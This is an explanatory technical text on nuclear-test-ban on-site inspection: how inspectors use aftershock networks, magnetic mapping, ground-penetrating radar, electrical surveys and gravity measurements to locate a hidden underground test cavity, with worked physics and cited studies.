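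In granite, there were fewer aftershocks than after an earthquake, but they faded about as slowly. In the weaker tuff, there were fewer still and they faded faster. Between day 10 and day 30, the aftershock rate fell to about a third in the granite and to less than a fifth in the weaker tuff. An inspection team therefore has less time to detect aftershocks in soft rock.

The 1993 experiment is the most relevant, because its yield is close to that of the small test that inspectors might have to find. This chemical explosion had a magnitude of 4.0, so the table's figure of 0.7 events a day on day 30 covers aftershocks down to magnitude −1. Including aftershocks down to magnitude −2 would raise the figure to about 9 a day. Ford and Labak are more optimistic about larger tests in hard rock. They expect stations several kilometres away to detect tens of aftershocks a day a month after a magnitude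 5 explosion, and about a tenth as many after a magnitude 4 explosion.

Joswig expects far fewer aftershocks, probably no more than one or a few a day in the initial period. Ford and Labak's figures are uncertain. None of their three sequences includes events smaller than magnitude −0.5, so everything below that is extrapolated. The 1993 team counted aftershocks at only a few points in time, and the fit relied on data from other explosions in similar rock. Some of the published values also disagree, and using the alternatives would double or nearly triple the two Nevada rates in the table. A team would do better to plan for Joswig's number.

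In the same data, the number of aftershocks per kilometre of distance from the Benham explosion fell steeply beyond about 750 metres. According to the fitted curve, half of the aftershocks beyond 750 metres were more than 1.3 kilometres from the explosion. A one-kiloton test, about a thousandth as powerful as Benham, would presumably produce a much tighter cluster. Inspectors would still look for the place where aftershocks are densest.

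### Setting out the instruments

The network is made up of mini-arrays, each with four seismometers connected to one recorder. *Seismic aftershock monitoring for on-site inspection purposes* (Labak, Arndt and Villagran, 2009) describes the version the CTBTO tried out in Kazakhstan in 2008. The central seismometer recorded motion in three directions, and the three others, about 100 metres from it, recorded only vertical motion.

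Estimates of how many arrays an inspection needs have varied. The Kazakhstan team had equipment for 30 mini-arrays and 10 single stations, and covered about 80% of the area. The CTBTO website now gives about 40 arrays. A draft equipment list in Sweeney's *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (2011) requires at least 50, and Häfner and colleagues also call for at least 50 for full coverage. On a regular grid, 50 arrays in 1,000 square kilometres would stand about 4.5 kilometres apart, and no point would be more than 3.2 kilometres from the nearest one. Joswig reports that in 2008 the network could at times detect magnitude −2 events at 3 to 4 kilometres, which fits this spacing.

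A good station site is quiet, on solid ground away from roads, machinery, running water and trees that move in the wind. Inspectors also need to reach it quickly. Gestermann (2015), in *Detection capability estimation of the IFE14 SAMS network*, describes how a team in Jordan in 2014 had to balance speed against careful site selection. The team started with a rough survey of geology, roads and buildings, but the mountains near the Dead Sea limited where stations could go. Gestermann's method uses the background noise recorded at each station to estimate the smallest event the network can detect, so that the team can move or add stations where coverage is poor. The same check can also reveal instruments that are faulty or have been tampered with.

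Installing the seismic arrays is heavy work. Inspectors have to dig in each seismometer, level it, measure its position and connect it with up to 100 metres of armoured cable. The draft list allows about 8 kilograms per seismometer, so the 200 seismometers for 50 arrays could weigh about 1.6 tonnes without batteries, cables and recorders. Recorders need to store at least two days of data, and the batteries should last two weeks. Radio links could send the data to the base camp, but participants in the 2011 workshop wanted more tests of them. Without them, teams must repeatedly drive to the arrays to collect the recordings.

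In 2008, ten seismologists installed most of the stations during the first four days of field work. According to Joswig's slides, four teams of two set up 27 mini-arrays between 4 and 8 September. At that pace, 50 arrays would take more than nine days, nearly half of the time left in the initial period after travel. The team could assign more people, but it has at most 40 members and other work to do. Häfner and colleagues therefore propose a sparser network for cases where time or terrain rules out the full one. They report in a conference abstract that a well-designed sparse network can still locate the smallest aftershocks, but they give no figures for how many it would miss.

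### Detecting and locating a small event

Automatic earthquake detectors usually compare the average signal over the last second or so with the average over the last minute, and raise an alarm when the ratio jumps. This works for events that stand out clearly from the noise. According to Joswig, a conventional network needs a signal about five times as strong as the noise, while the method he calls nanoseismic monitoring works with signals only as strong as the noise. Analysts using it learn to recognise the shape of a small local event in images that show how the energy at each frequency changes over time. Joswig, Walter and Häfner state in *Forensic Seismology for On-Site Inspection and Basic Research* that the CTBTO's software for aftershock monitoring grew out of this method.

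Once analysts have found an event, they can estimate its distance from a single array. Compressional (P) waves travel faster than shear (S) waves, so the delay between the two arrivals grows with distance:

distance = delay × (v_P × v_S) / (v_P − v_S)

If P waves travel at 5 kilometres per second and S waves at 3, each second of delay between their arrivals corresponds to 7.5 kilometres of distance from the sensor. A delay of 0.4 seconds puts the event 3 kilometres away, and misreading that delay by 0.04 seconds changes the estimated distance by 300 metres.

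The direction comes from the order in which the wave reaches the four seismometers. At 5 kilometres per second, a wave moving along the ground crosses 100 metres in 20 milliseconds. The draft list requires recorders to take at least 500 samples a second, or one every 2 milliseconds. A timing error of one sample can put the bearing off by about 6 degrees, which is again about 300 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres. These two errors show why an accuracy of a few hundred metres is plausible but not guaranteed. Combining several arrays reduces them. Wave speeds also vary with the rock, so the speeds assumed in the calculation introduce another error. Ford and Labak suspect that models which ignore the damaged rock around the cavity have misplaced some aftershocks.

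### Sorting out everything else

Most of what the network records is unrelated to an explosion. The Kazakhstan network produced 15 to 30 gigabytes of data a day, which two to six people screened by hand. In nine days, they identified 360 events, including many distant earthquakes. Joswig reports that only 15 were or might have been inside the inspection area, and the margin of error for some of those extended beyond its boundary.

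Some signals are easy to exclude. A distant earthquake has a long delay between its P and S waves. Sound from an aircraft or a gunshot travels through the air at about 340 metres per second, so it takes around 300 milliseconds to cross 100 metres, fifteen times as long as the seismic wave in the last example. A passing lorry produces a long rumble whose direction changes as it moves. Wind shakes each seismometer differently, so the four recordings don't match.

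Quarry blasts and natural earthquakes are harder to distinguish from aftershocks. An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions and produces strong P waves, while slip along a fracture produces relatively strong S waves. The ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength can therefore separate a blast from a small earthquake. But a natural earthquake and an aftershock of a nuclear test may both be slips on a fracture, with the same ratio, so inspectors have to tell them apart by where the events cluster, how shallow they are and whether their number declines as expected.

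Researchers have tried to automate more of this work. One method compares the recording of a known event with each stretch of the continuous data and flags close matches. It can find events hidden in the noise, but it needs a clear first example, which an inspection team will not have when it arrives. Machine learning usually needs even more examples. Häfner and colleagues describe an image-recognition method designed for cases with little training data, though their abstract does not give its success rate.

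*Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) compares seven algorithms on a harder task, sorting events into seven classes that include nuclear explosions, chemical explosions, collapses and several kinds of earthquake. The best one classified 93.5% of events correctly. On the 360 events from 2008, that accuracy would mean about 23 mistakes, more than the 15 events that mattered. The error rate could be higher, because an algorithm trained on ordinary seismic records may do worse on events of magnitude −2. For now, software can reduce the number of recordings people have to look at, but analysts would still need to check any event that might decide where the team goes next.

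### North Korea's long sequence

The best-studied recent case is the North Korean test of 3 September 2017, which had a magnitude of 6.1. A magnitude 4.1 event followed about eight and a half minutes later, and seismologists interpret it as the collapse of the cavity. Smaller events have continued for years.

Kitov (2021), in *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests*, searched the records of two seismic arrays about 400 and 440 kilometres from the test site, using 29 known explosions and aftershocks as templates. He listed 89 events between September 2016 and October 2021. By comparing their waveforms, he assigned 32 to the September 2016 test and 46 to the 2017 test, and left 11 undecided. Activity had increased again in 2021, with 22 events by 1 October. Kitov suggested that the damaged zones around the two cavities were affecting each other,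 and that the chimneys were still growing upward and might eventually reach the surface.

Later work points to faults rather than collapsing cavities as the cause. Dando, Dichiarante and colleagues, in *Investigating the seismicity around the DPRK test site*, used similar methods to find 198 events, with a peak of 48 in 2023 and 33 in 2024. Using precise locations from other studies for some 20 events, they placed two clusters about 8 kilometres north-northwest of the test site and another about 6 kilometres to the northeast. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Analyses of Small Seismic Events Around the Underground Nuclear Test Site*, located 78 events relative to one another, with a horizontal uncertainty of about 200 metres. The events form several clusters, and some lie along straight lines, which suggests previously unmapped faults. The ratio of P to S waves indicates that all the events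 they analysed were earthquakes. The 2017 test may have activated these faults, but collapsing cavities would not explain clusters several kilometres away.

The newer explanation is more convincing because it rests on more precise locations, while Kitov had to infer most positions from the similarity of signals at two distant arrays. An inspection team that mistook the largest clusters for the site of the explosion would set up its next surveys 6 to 8 kilometres from the cavity. A local network would do better than the distant stations because it could also record the much smaller events close to the cavity, but the team would still need to recognise that the more conspicuous clusters did not mark the explosion site.

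North Korea's case is also weak evidence of how long inspectors can normally wait. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) calls a five-year aftershock sequence exceptional for explosions of this size. Kitov found only nine aftershocks from the 2013 and January 2016 tests combined, and none after the 2009 test. But the distant arrays can detect only events of about magnitude 2 or more, so the smaller tests may have produced many aftershocks that a local network would have recorded.

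### When the method fails

A small explosion in soft rock may cause so few aftershocks that inspectors record none. Ford and Labak treat aftershocks as random events with a known average rate, so the chance of recording none is e^(−N), where N is the expected number. If K is 1 instead of 10, a team that records from day 10 to day 30 can expect 1.1 aftershocks and has a 33% chance of recording none. From day 30 to day 50, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance of recording none is 60%. A test in a large chamber, built to muffle the explosion, would presumably damage less rock and cause even fewer aftershocks.

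Noise also hides aftershocks. If wind or traffic raises the smallest detectable magnitude from −2 to −1, the team misses about nine in ten of those it would otherwise have detected, as if K had dropped from 10 to 1. In Kazakhstan, heavy rain and strong wind reduced the network's sensitivity on three of the first days of recording. An inspected state that wanted to hide a test could add noise by keeping trucks or quarries busy, and it would have an innocent explanation for both.

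In seismically active regions, the team may face too many events. After Benham, a nearby earthquake of magnitude 3.7 on the fifteenth day set off a new burst of activity, and Ford and Labak had to exclude all later data from their fit. Even North Korea, which several studies describe as having had little seismicity before the tests, may have been more active than that. *seismicity for parts of the northern Korean peninsula* (2025) reports several hundred small events a year in and near the north of the country between 2004 and 2010, including natural earthquakes and blasting. Ford and Labak also cite a deliberate mine collapse whose aftershocks faded with an exponent of 1.3, close to Benham's 1.36, so a decline like Benham's does not prove that there was a nuclear explosion.

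An earthquake should produce many more aftershocks than an explosion of the same size. Ford and Labak describe an earlier study that used a model of earthquake aftershocks to test this. A clear shortfall would count against a natural cause, provided that the network was sensitive enough and arrived in time. But a lack of aftershocks would not help the inspectors decide where to look, so they would have to choose sites for the slower surveys from what they had seen on the ground and from the air, and from any radioactive traces they had found.

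## Finding buried traces: magnetic, radar and electrical surveys

Once the continuation period begins, the team can also use magnetic mapping, ground-penetrating radar and electrical conductivity measurements at the places it has singled out. These methods mainly detect what people have put into the ground, although CTBTO also expects electrical measurements that reach below the upper few metres to help find the cavity.

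### Magnetic mapping

A magnetometer measures the strength of the magnetic field. The Earth's field is about 50,000 nanotesla at middle latitudes. One common type of instrument, the proton magnetometer, briefly magnetises a hydrogen-rich liquid. The hydrogen nuclei then wobble like spinning tops at a frequency proportional to the field, about 2,100 times a second at 50,000 nanotesla. Electronics can measure this frequency very precisely, so even portable instruments can detect changes of a tenth of a nanotesla.

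Steel distorts the field because the Earth magnetises it, and because it often keeps some magnetism from its manufacture. Seen from several times its own length away, a steel object acts like a small bar magnet, and its greatest effect on the field is

anomaly = 200 × m / r³

where the anomaly is in nanotesla, r is the distance in metres and m is the magnetic moment, a measure of the object's strength as a magnet, in ampere square metres (A m²). A few hundred kilograms of steel might have a moment of 100 A m², although this varies a lot with the steel's shape and history. Such an object produces at most 20 nanotesla at 10 metres, 0.7 at 30 metres and 0.02 at 100 metres. If the smallest anomaly the team can recognise is 1 nanotesla, the object disappears beyond 27 metres. To be visible at twice that distance, it would need eight times the moment.

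The steel casing of a deep hole can be detected from farther away than this formula suggests, because it is long. At the Nevada Test Site, the US Geological Survey clearly detected the steel liner of a hole prepared for a nuclear device, using a magnetometer lowered into boreholes 20 and 25 metres away. *Borehole Magnetometry* (Nelson, 1990) models the liner as a magnetic pole at each end. The field of a single pole falls with the square of distance, and the cube law applies only well beyond the liner's length. In Nelson's model, the liner turns a compass by more than 8 degrees at 12 metres and by 1 degree at 36 metres, whereas the cube law would have reduced the effect 27-fold over that range. One degree corresponds to about 400 nanotesla at the test site, so by the square law the end of the liner would still produce roughly 50 nanotesla at 100 metres, provided the liner is longer than 100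 metres.

Some casings are less conspicuous. The Nevada liner was about 2 metres wide, much wider than the casing of an oil well. Nelson also cites pole strengths for 25 ordinary wells, and the strongest is more than 40 times the weakest.

The Earth's field also changes with time, by tens of nanotesla over a quiet day and by much more during a magnetic storm. An operator who walks a line for an hour could mistake such a change for a buried object. To prevent this, the team leaves a second magnetometer at a fixed base station and subtracts its readings from the survey readings taken at the same times.

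A gradiometer solves the same problem with two sensors a fixed distance apart. Changes over time affect both sensors equally, so subtracting one reading from the other removes them. This leaves the gradient, the change in the field per metre. For a compact object, the gradient falls with the fourth power of distance. The example object has a gradient of 6 nanotesla per metre at a distance of 10 metres but only 0.07 at 30 metres. A gradiometer is therefore poor at finding anything deep, but it is good at picking out shallow steel against the broad anomalies of deep rock.

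In *Geophysical Investigation for Buried Drums*, DeReamer and Pierce (2018) set out to find single steel drums buried up to 3 metres deep on a 40-hectare site. Field tests showed that measuring the vertical magnetic gradient at a spacing of 1.5 metres worked best. Covering the site in parallel lines at that spacing means walking about 265 kilometres. A casing is easier to find because its anomaly is wider, so the lines can be farther apart. If aftershocks have narrowed the search to a circle with a radius of 300 metres, lines 10 metres apart add up to 28 kilometres, which two operators could cover in a day. Covering the largest permitted inspection area at the same spacing would take 100,000 kilometres of lines.

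*Geophysical methods for locating abandoned wells* (Frischknecht, Muth and colleagues, 1983) concluded that surveying from an aircraft may become cost-effective once the search area reaches a few square miles. *Location of Abandoned Wells by Magnetic Surveys* (Frischknecht, Grette and colleagues, 1985) reports aerial surveys of oil fields in Oklahoma and Colorado. The team chose a height of 61 metres and lines 100 metres apart so that the well casings they were looking for would produce at least 1 nanotesla. At 100 knots, covering 1,000 square kilometres with that line spacing would take 54 hours, not counting turns. The 100 A m² object would produce less than 0.1 nanotesla at that height, so the survey might find cased holes but not smaller pieces of steel.

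The aircraft itself produces magnetic noise, from its steel parts, its wiring and the electric currents that arise in its metal skin as it turns in the Earth's field. Frischknecht and colleagues put the sensor on a boom behind the tail and used coils and strips of magnetic alloy to cancel most of the remaining noise. Turbulence still sometimes added more than 1 nanotesla of noise before corrections, so they flew only early in the morning or late in the afternoon, when the air was calmer. An inspected state could legally spoil such a survey by insisting that the aircraft fly higher over sensitive sites. Going from 61 to 150 metres would weaken the signal from a compact object at the surface 15-fold.

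Drones can fly lower and more slowly. Sagaradze, Dorosev and colleagues, in *Potential Application of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles for On-Site Inspection*, show a magnetic map made from a height of 30 metres at 5 metres per second, and recommend drones for areas of 1 to 10 square kilometres that the team has already selected. Surveying 10 square kilometres in lines 30 metres apart would take about 18 hours of flight. The drone's motors and propellers disturb the measurement, so the team has to hang the sensor from a mount that limits its rotation, and filter the data afterwards. Measuring from a little above the ground can also help, because small magnetic sources at the surface can dominate ground data and hide what lies below, as a survey of an Italian plain in *Atti del 42° Convegno Nazionale* (2024) notes. The treaty's position on drones is unclear, however, because its rules for additional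 flights assume an aircraft with people on board, according to Sagaradze and colleagues.

Anything made of steel can cause a false alarm. On an aeromagnetic map of an Oklahoma oil field, USGS's *Magnetic Surveys for Locating Abandoned Wells* (1995) attributes the anomalies that matched no known well to tanks, metal buildings or hidden wells, but the map alone cannot show which. Volcanic rock can also cause false alarms, because it keeps the magnetism it acquired as it cooled. In the Nevada boreholes, the layers of tuff above 350 metres produced large swings in the readings. The method can also miss a hole. Some of the Oklahoma wells had no anomaly, probably because they had no casing. A state could make a hole harder to detect by pulling out the upper part of its casing, which would leave the remaining steel further from the inspectors' instruments.

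### Ground-penetrating radar

Radar can also find objects that contain no iron. The instrument sends short pulses of radio waves into the ground and records the strength and delay of the echoes. Waves reflect where the ground's electrical properties change, mainly its permittivity. Geophysicists give permittivity relative to empty space, so that air has a value of 1, dry sand 3 to 5 and water about 80. If the wave passes from a material with permittivity ε₁ to one with ε₂, the reflected share of its amplitude is

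R = (√ε₁ − √ε₂) / (√ε₁ + √ε₂)

The boundary between soil with a permittivity of 9 and an air-filled void reflects half the amplitude of a radar wave. If the same soil borders a filled trench that is slightly moister and has a permittivity of 12, the boundary reflects only 7%. Metal reflects nearly all of the wave, so radar can't detect what lies beneath a steel plate.

The team calculates an object's depth from the echo's delay and the radar wave's speed in the ground. CLU-IN, a US website on cleaning up contaminated land, gives this speed as the speed of light divided by the square root of the ground's permittivity. At a permittivity of 9, the wave travels 0.1 metres per nanosecond, and an echo from 10 metres down returns after 200 nanoseconds. If the team assumes a permittivity of 9 and the true value is 16, it will overestimate the depth by a third.

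An operator pulls the antennas along parallel lines, often less than a metre apart for small targets. A pipe that crosses the line appears in the recording as an arch, because the antenna is further from the pipe when approaching and moving away than when directly above it. Analysts use the shape of the arch to calculate the wave's speed and correct the estimated depth. Software can then collapse the arch to a point.

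How deep radar can see depends mostly on how well the soil conducts electricity. The passing wave drives small currents in the soil, which turn its energy into heat. In fairly resistive ground, the loss is

loss in decibels per metre = 1.64 × σ / √ε

where σ is the conductivity in millisiemens per metre. Every 10 decibels reduce the power tenfold. The next table uses a permittivity of 9 and assumes that the radar can lose 60 decibels in the soil and still pick up the echo.

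| Conductivity | Loss per metre, one way | Loss to a target 10 m down and back | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mS/m (dry sand) | 0.55 dB | 11 dB | 55 m |
| 10 mS/m (moist loam) | 5.5 dB | 110 dB | 5.5 m |
| 50 mS/m (wet clay) | 27 dB | 550 dB | 1.1 m |

In dry sand, about one thirteenth of the power survives the 20-metre round trip, and in moist loam about a hundred-billionth. These figures exclude the power lost because the wave spreads out and is only partly reflected. The figure for dry sand is consistent with the record of up to 50 metres in dry sand and gravel cited by the US Environmental Protection Agency. DeReamer and Pierce found that clay soil severely limited both radar and electrical methods at their site, so they relied on magnetic data.

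Frequency does not appear in the formula, but it matters in practice. Low frequencies reach deeper because water absorbs less of their energy and stones scatter long waves less, but they show less detail. At 0.1 metres per nanosecond, a 100-megahertz wave is 1 metre long and a 400-megahertz wave is 25 centimetres long. Radar can separate two surfaces only if they are at least about a quarter of a wavelength apart, which is 25 centimetres at 100 megahertz and about 6 centimetres at 400. A team would choose the higher frequency to look for cables under 1 metre of soil and the lower one to look for a shaft under 5 metres of fill.

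*TIPS*, a note from the manufacturer Sensoft, explains that operators can estimate the radar's reach from an earlier measurement of the ground's conductivity. An inspection team could take that measurement with a quick electrical survey and leave the radar at the base camp if the soil turned out to be clay.

Boulders, tree roots, animal burrows and the water table all reflect radar waves and cause false alarms. An unshielded antenna also picks up reflections from trees, vehicles and power lines above ground. These reflections travel through the air three times as fast as waves in the soil, so they may look like deep objects, but interpreters can recognise them by their speed. In the CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Equipment Testing and Curriculum Development Activity* (2008), future inspectors practised telling targets apart by using magnetometers, radar and electrical instruments over objects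 that others had buried at known depths in Leicester.

### Measuring electrical conductivity

Electrical surveys cover a greater range of depths than radar but produce a much blurrier picture. They measure the ground's conductivity, which is how well it carries current, or the inverse, resistivity, which is given in ohm-metres. Soil with a conductivity of 10 millisiemens per metre has a resistivity of 100 ohm-metres.

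The fastest type of electrical survey needs no contact with the ground. A coil carrying an alternating current produces a changing magnetic field, which drives currents in the soil and in any metal. These currents produce their own magnetic field, which a second coil measures. In moderately conductive soil, the part of this signal that lags behind the original field indicates the soil's conductivity. A strong signal in step with the original field often comes from metal. One person can survey a line at walking pace with a small instrument.

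Two limits set the depth of this frequency-domain method. The first is the distance between the coils. As a rule of thumb, the instrument senses down to about one and a half times that distance, so coils 4 metres apart reach about 6 metres. The second limit is the skin depth, at which the ground has weakened the field to 37% of its strength at the surface:

skin depth in metres = 500 × √(resistivity / frequency)

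In ground of 100 ohm-metres, the skin depth is 50 metres at 10,000 hertz and 160 metres at 1,000 hertz. When the coils are close together, their spacing therefore usually limits how deep the survey can reach more than the skin depth does. To look deeper, the team has to move the coils further apart, which makes the work slower and the results less detailed.

The time-domain method uses a large loop of wire on the ground. The team runs a steady current through it and then switches it off abruptly. The collapsing magnetic field sets off currents in the ground, which spread downward and outward like a widening smoke ring while they fade. A receiver records the fading field, and later readings correspond to greater depths:

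depth in metres = 1,260 × √(resistivity × time in seconds)

In ground with a resistivity of 100 ohm-metres, the currents reach 40 metres after a hundredth of a millisecond and 126 metres after a tenth of a millisecond. The signal therefore easily reaches the depth of a test, but by then the ring of current is a few hundred metres across, and a cavity 24 metres wide affects only a small part of it. Metal near the surface is much easier to detect, because currents in it fade slowly and may still be strong when the soil's response has almost gone.

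Resistivity tomography instead sends current directly into the ground. The crew hammers a row of steel electrodes into the soil and connects them to a cable. The instrument passes current between two electrodes and measures the voltage between two others, then repeats this with hundreds of other combinations. If the four electrodes are equally spaced at a distance a, the resistivity of uniform ground would be

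resistivity = 2π × a × voltage / current

Moving the electrodes further apart sends more of the current deep into the ground. With equal spacing, half of the signal comes from below a depth of about a sixth of the distance between the outer electrodes. For that depth to be 150 metres, the line has to be almost 900 metres long, and the survey reaches that deep only near the middle of the line. Each line gives a single vertical slice through the ground, so a team that is unsure where the target lies needs several parallel lines. Dry or rocky soil makes good electrical contact difficult, so crews often have to pour salt water around the electrodes.

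A void can raise or lower the measured resistivity, depending on what fills it. Air hardly conducts, so current flows around an air-filled void and the resistivity goes up. Groundwater conducts because it contains dissolved salts, so a flooded void in granite may appear as a conductor. In wet clay, which conducts about as well as ordinary groundwater, a flooded void may be invisible. A half-flooded void can be harder to detect than a dry or fully flooded one because the two effects partly cancel.

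Fractured rock is ambiguous for a similar reason. Rizzello, Koivisto and colleagues used Archie's law, a standard formula for porous rock, in their 2025 simulations of test sites for the CTBTO, Rizzello, Koivisto and colleagues (2025), in *Development of OSI Forward Modelling Capacity for Non-Seismic Geophysical Techniques*. In simplified form, with typical exponents, it states that

rock resistivity = water resistivity / (porosity² × saturation²)

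where saturation is the share of the pore space that contains water. If an explosion doubles the porosity and the pores stay full, resistivity drops to a quarter. If half of the water then drains away, resistivity rises fourfold and is back where it started. A survey of such rock would find nothing unusual.

Interpreters infer the resistivity at depth from measurements at the surface. Software divides the ground into blocks, calculates what the electrodes would have recorded, and adjusts each block's resistivity until the calculation matches the data. Many models match equally well. For example, a conductive layer 2 metres thick with a resistivity of 50 ohm-metres carries as much current along its length as one 4 metres thick with 100 ohm-metres, and the two can be almost indistinguishable from the surface. The software usually selects the smoothest model, which makes a sharp-edged cavity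 look like a broad, faint patch. A borehole or another kind of survey can rule out some of the alternatives.

Clay lenses, the water table and old drainage ditches often cause false alarms in all electrical surveys. Metal fences and pipelines especially disturb induction instruments, and power lines add noise. Frischknecht, Muth and colleagues note that a well casing can significantly change resistivity readings, which helps in finding the casing but makes the rock around it harder to see. In simulations by Rizzello and colleagues, a casing dominated the time-domain response of a whole collapsed test site.

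Inspectors are also trying methods that need no transmitter. CTBTO's *Enhancing On-site Inspection Capabilities* reports that the organization first used its new equipment for measuring spontaneous potential, the small natural voltages that flowing groundwater can create, at a cave in Slovakia in October 2025. *A comparison study of magnetotelluric and electrical resistivity surveys* (Teye, 2025) compared tomography with magnetotellurics, which uses natural variations in the Earth's electric and magnetic fields and reaches much deeper than most electrode lines.

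### Choosing a method

European guidelines for people planning archaeological surveys, which use the same instruments, state that there is no single best technique because the ground affects how each one responds (EAC). For an inspection team, whether radar is worth trying depends mostly on the soil. In dry sand, radar could find a trench or a plastic pipe that a magnetometer would miss. In clay, the team would have to rely on magnetic mapping and induction instead. In volcanic rock, magnetic maps may be so cluttered that radar or induction works better.

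Terrain matters most for resistivity tomography, because a crew cannot easily lay a straight 900-metre line across cliffs or dense forest. Sloping ground also distorts the data. Rizzello and colleagues simulated a tunnel with metal rails and doors in a hillside. Magnetic mapping could detect the tunnel on slopes of up to 20 degrees at middle magnetic latitudes, while tomography was only partly suitable, and only up to 15 degrees. The time-domain method worked in every case they simulated, presumably because the tunnel contained so much metal.

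The team may have only 32 days left for all the surveys of the continuation period, so it would make sense to start with the fastest. Magnetic mapping and shallow induction can cover the ground at walking pace, and the team can also use the induction data to estimate how deep radar would reach. It could then use radar over the most promising spots and reserve tomography for a few lines where it suspects something deeper. Even the Nevada liner would produce a magnetic field of at most about half a nanotesla at the nearest instrument if it lay at the centre of a large restricted-access site, a kilometre away.

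Shafts and casings are much easier to detect than the cavity. The next table compares the reference cavity with objects closer to the surface. The magnetic figure for the cavity assumes fairly magnetic rock, with a susceptibility (the ease with which the Earth's field magnetises it) of 0.005. The resistivity figures assume a uniform flow of current around an air-filled sphere, which changes the measured resistivity by roughly the cube of the ratio of its radius to its depth.

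| Method | Reference cavity | Closer target | What a team can work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mapping | 0.09 nT | 50 nT, end of a long liner like Nevada's at 100 m | About 1 nT from an aircraft, somewhat less on the ground |
| Radar, soil at 1 mS/m | 150 dB lost on the way to the roof and back | 3 dB lost to a pipe 3 m down and back | A loss of about 60 dB |
| Resistivity tomography | 0.05% change | 12% change, void of 1.5 m radius centred 3 m down | A change of about 1% or more |

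On these figures, all three methods miss the reference cavity by a wide margin. Simulations by Rizzello and colleagues are more favourable. For a cavity with damaged rock around it but no chimney, they calculated magnetic anomalies of 1.6 to 96 nanotesla and resistivity changes of 1.8 to 12.9%, and they rated tomography "generally useful". With a chimney, the magnetic anomalies rose to between 30 and 227 nanotesla. The simulated cavities have radii of 13 to 45 metres at depths of 100 to 500 metres, and the models include the damaged rock, which takes up far more space than the void. The models also assume fairly magnetic rock. In limestone or sandstone, which often have less than a tenth of that susceptibility, the magnetic anomalies would be proportionally smaller.

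The simulations therefore give inspectors a reason to try these methods on the damaged zone, especially if a chimney has brought it closer to the surface. But the altered rock may be only a natural fault zone, so it is weaker evidence of a test than a hidden casing.

If the state placed the device in a vertical shaft, the cavity should lie almost directly below the casing, and the team can centre its deeper surveys there. A tunnel entrance is less helpful, because the explosion may have taken place hundreds of metres further into the mountain. The team could try to follow the tunnel's rails and pipes from the surface, but their signals become too weak to trace as the tunnel runs deeper under the slope.

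## Looking for the cavity: gravity, active seismic and resonance surveys

If the state has pulled out the casing and cleared the surface, the team has to look for the underground damage itself. The cavity and its rubble chimney are less dense than the surrounding rock, and seismic waves behave differently in and around them. Gravity mapping and active seismic surveys use these differences to search at depths radar cannot reach. Resonance seismometry is supposed to do the same, but specialists still disagree about what it is.

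### The gravity of missing rock

Gravity is slightly weaker above a void because the rock that used to fill it is missing. A mass M at a distance d attracts with strength G × M / d², where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10^-11 in SI units. A uniform sphere attracts as if all its mass were at its centre, so the missing rock can be treated as a point mass at the depth z of the cavity's centre.

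A gravimeter measures only the vertical part of this attraction, which is the full strength multiplied by z / d. At a horizontal distance x from the spot directly above the centre, d² equals x² + z², so the void reduces gravity by

reduction = G × M × z / (x² + z²)^(3/2)

The reference cavity has a volume of about 7,240 cubic metres, so 18.1 million kilograms of rock are missing. Directly above it, where x is zero, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^-8 metres per second squared, or 5.4 microgals. A microgal is about a billionth of the gravity at the Earth's surface. The effect falls to half at x = 0.77 × z, which is 115 metres to the side, so it spreads over an area much wider than the cavity.

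The reduction depends strongly on the cavity's contents, depth and size, and on the density of the rock. If groundwater fills the cavity, it replaces part of the missing mass and the reduction shrinks to 3.2 microgals. At a depth of 300 metres, the same empty cavity would produce a reduction of 1.3 microgals. In soft rock with a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre, a cavity with a 17-metre radius would produce a reduction of 12 microgals at the original depth, even though each cubic metre of missing rock weighs less.

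### What a collapse changes

When the roof falls in, the void breaks up into many small gaps between the pieces of rubble. No rock leaves the ground, so the total volume of empty space and the missing mass stay the same. But the gaps now extend up the chimney, closer to the gravimeter.

Suppose the reference cavity collapses and leaves a chimney with the same radius as the cavity, rising 60 metres from the cavity's centre. The rubble fills about 30,800 cubic metres, of which the original 7,240 cubic metres of empty space make up 24%. If the gaps are evenly distributed, the missing mass is centred about 124 metres down instead of 150, and the reduction in gravity directly above it grows from 5.4 to about 8 microgals. If the rubble packed tightly and left most of the void at the top of the chimney, some 100 metres down, the reduction would be 12 microgals.

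These figures ignore the displaced rock packed around the cavity. Schneider, Esterhazy and colleagues expect only small gravity anomalies from explosion cavities for this reason (*Seismic resonances of spherical acoustic cavities*, 2017). If that rock formed an even shell, it would cancel the whole 5.4-microgal reduction before the collapse. After the collapse, the shell would still add 5.4 microgals while the rubble subtracted about 8, leaving a reduction of about 3. A collapse could therefore make a hidden cavity measurable, but with a weaker signal than the simple calculation gives.

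Larger explosions are easier to find, even at greater depth. *Integrated Geophysical Analysis at a Legacy Test Site* (Yang, Mellors and colleagues, 2015) reports a clear gravity low over a Nevada test about 600 metres deep. To produce 5.4 microgals from that depth, a cavity would need 16 times the missing rock of the reference cavity, but a radius of only 30 metres would be enough.

### From a reading to an anomaly

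A field gravimeter is essentially a weight on a very sensitive spring. Under good conditions, a careful crew can keep the total error at each station to perhaps 5 to 10 microgals, about as large as the signal from the reference cavity. Much of this error comes from correcting for effects unrelated to the cavity, some far larger than the cavity's signal. The next table gives approximate values for rock with a density of 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre.

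| Effect | Size | Uncorrected amount that matches the reference cavity |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the instrument | 2 microgals per centimetre | 2.6 centimetres |
| North-south position, at 45 degrees latitude | 0.8 microgals per metre | 7 metres |
| Tides in the solid Earth | Up to about 50 microgals an hour | 6 minutes |
| Soil in place of rock, 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre lighter | 25 microgals per metre of thickness | 21 centimetres |
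| Change in the water table, where pores make up 10% of the rock | 4 microgals per metre | 1.3 metres |

Height matters because gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, so the crew has to survey the height of every station to within about a centimetre. This often takes longer than the gravity reading. The Moon and the Sun cause tides by pulling on the instrument and deforming the ground, but software can predict these effects accurately. Drift is less predictable, because the spring slowly stretches and reacts to bumps on the road. Crews return to a base station every hour or two, measure how much the reading has changed and spread that change over the stations in between.

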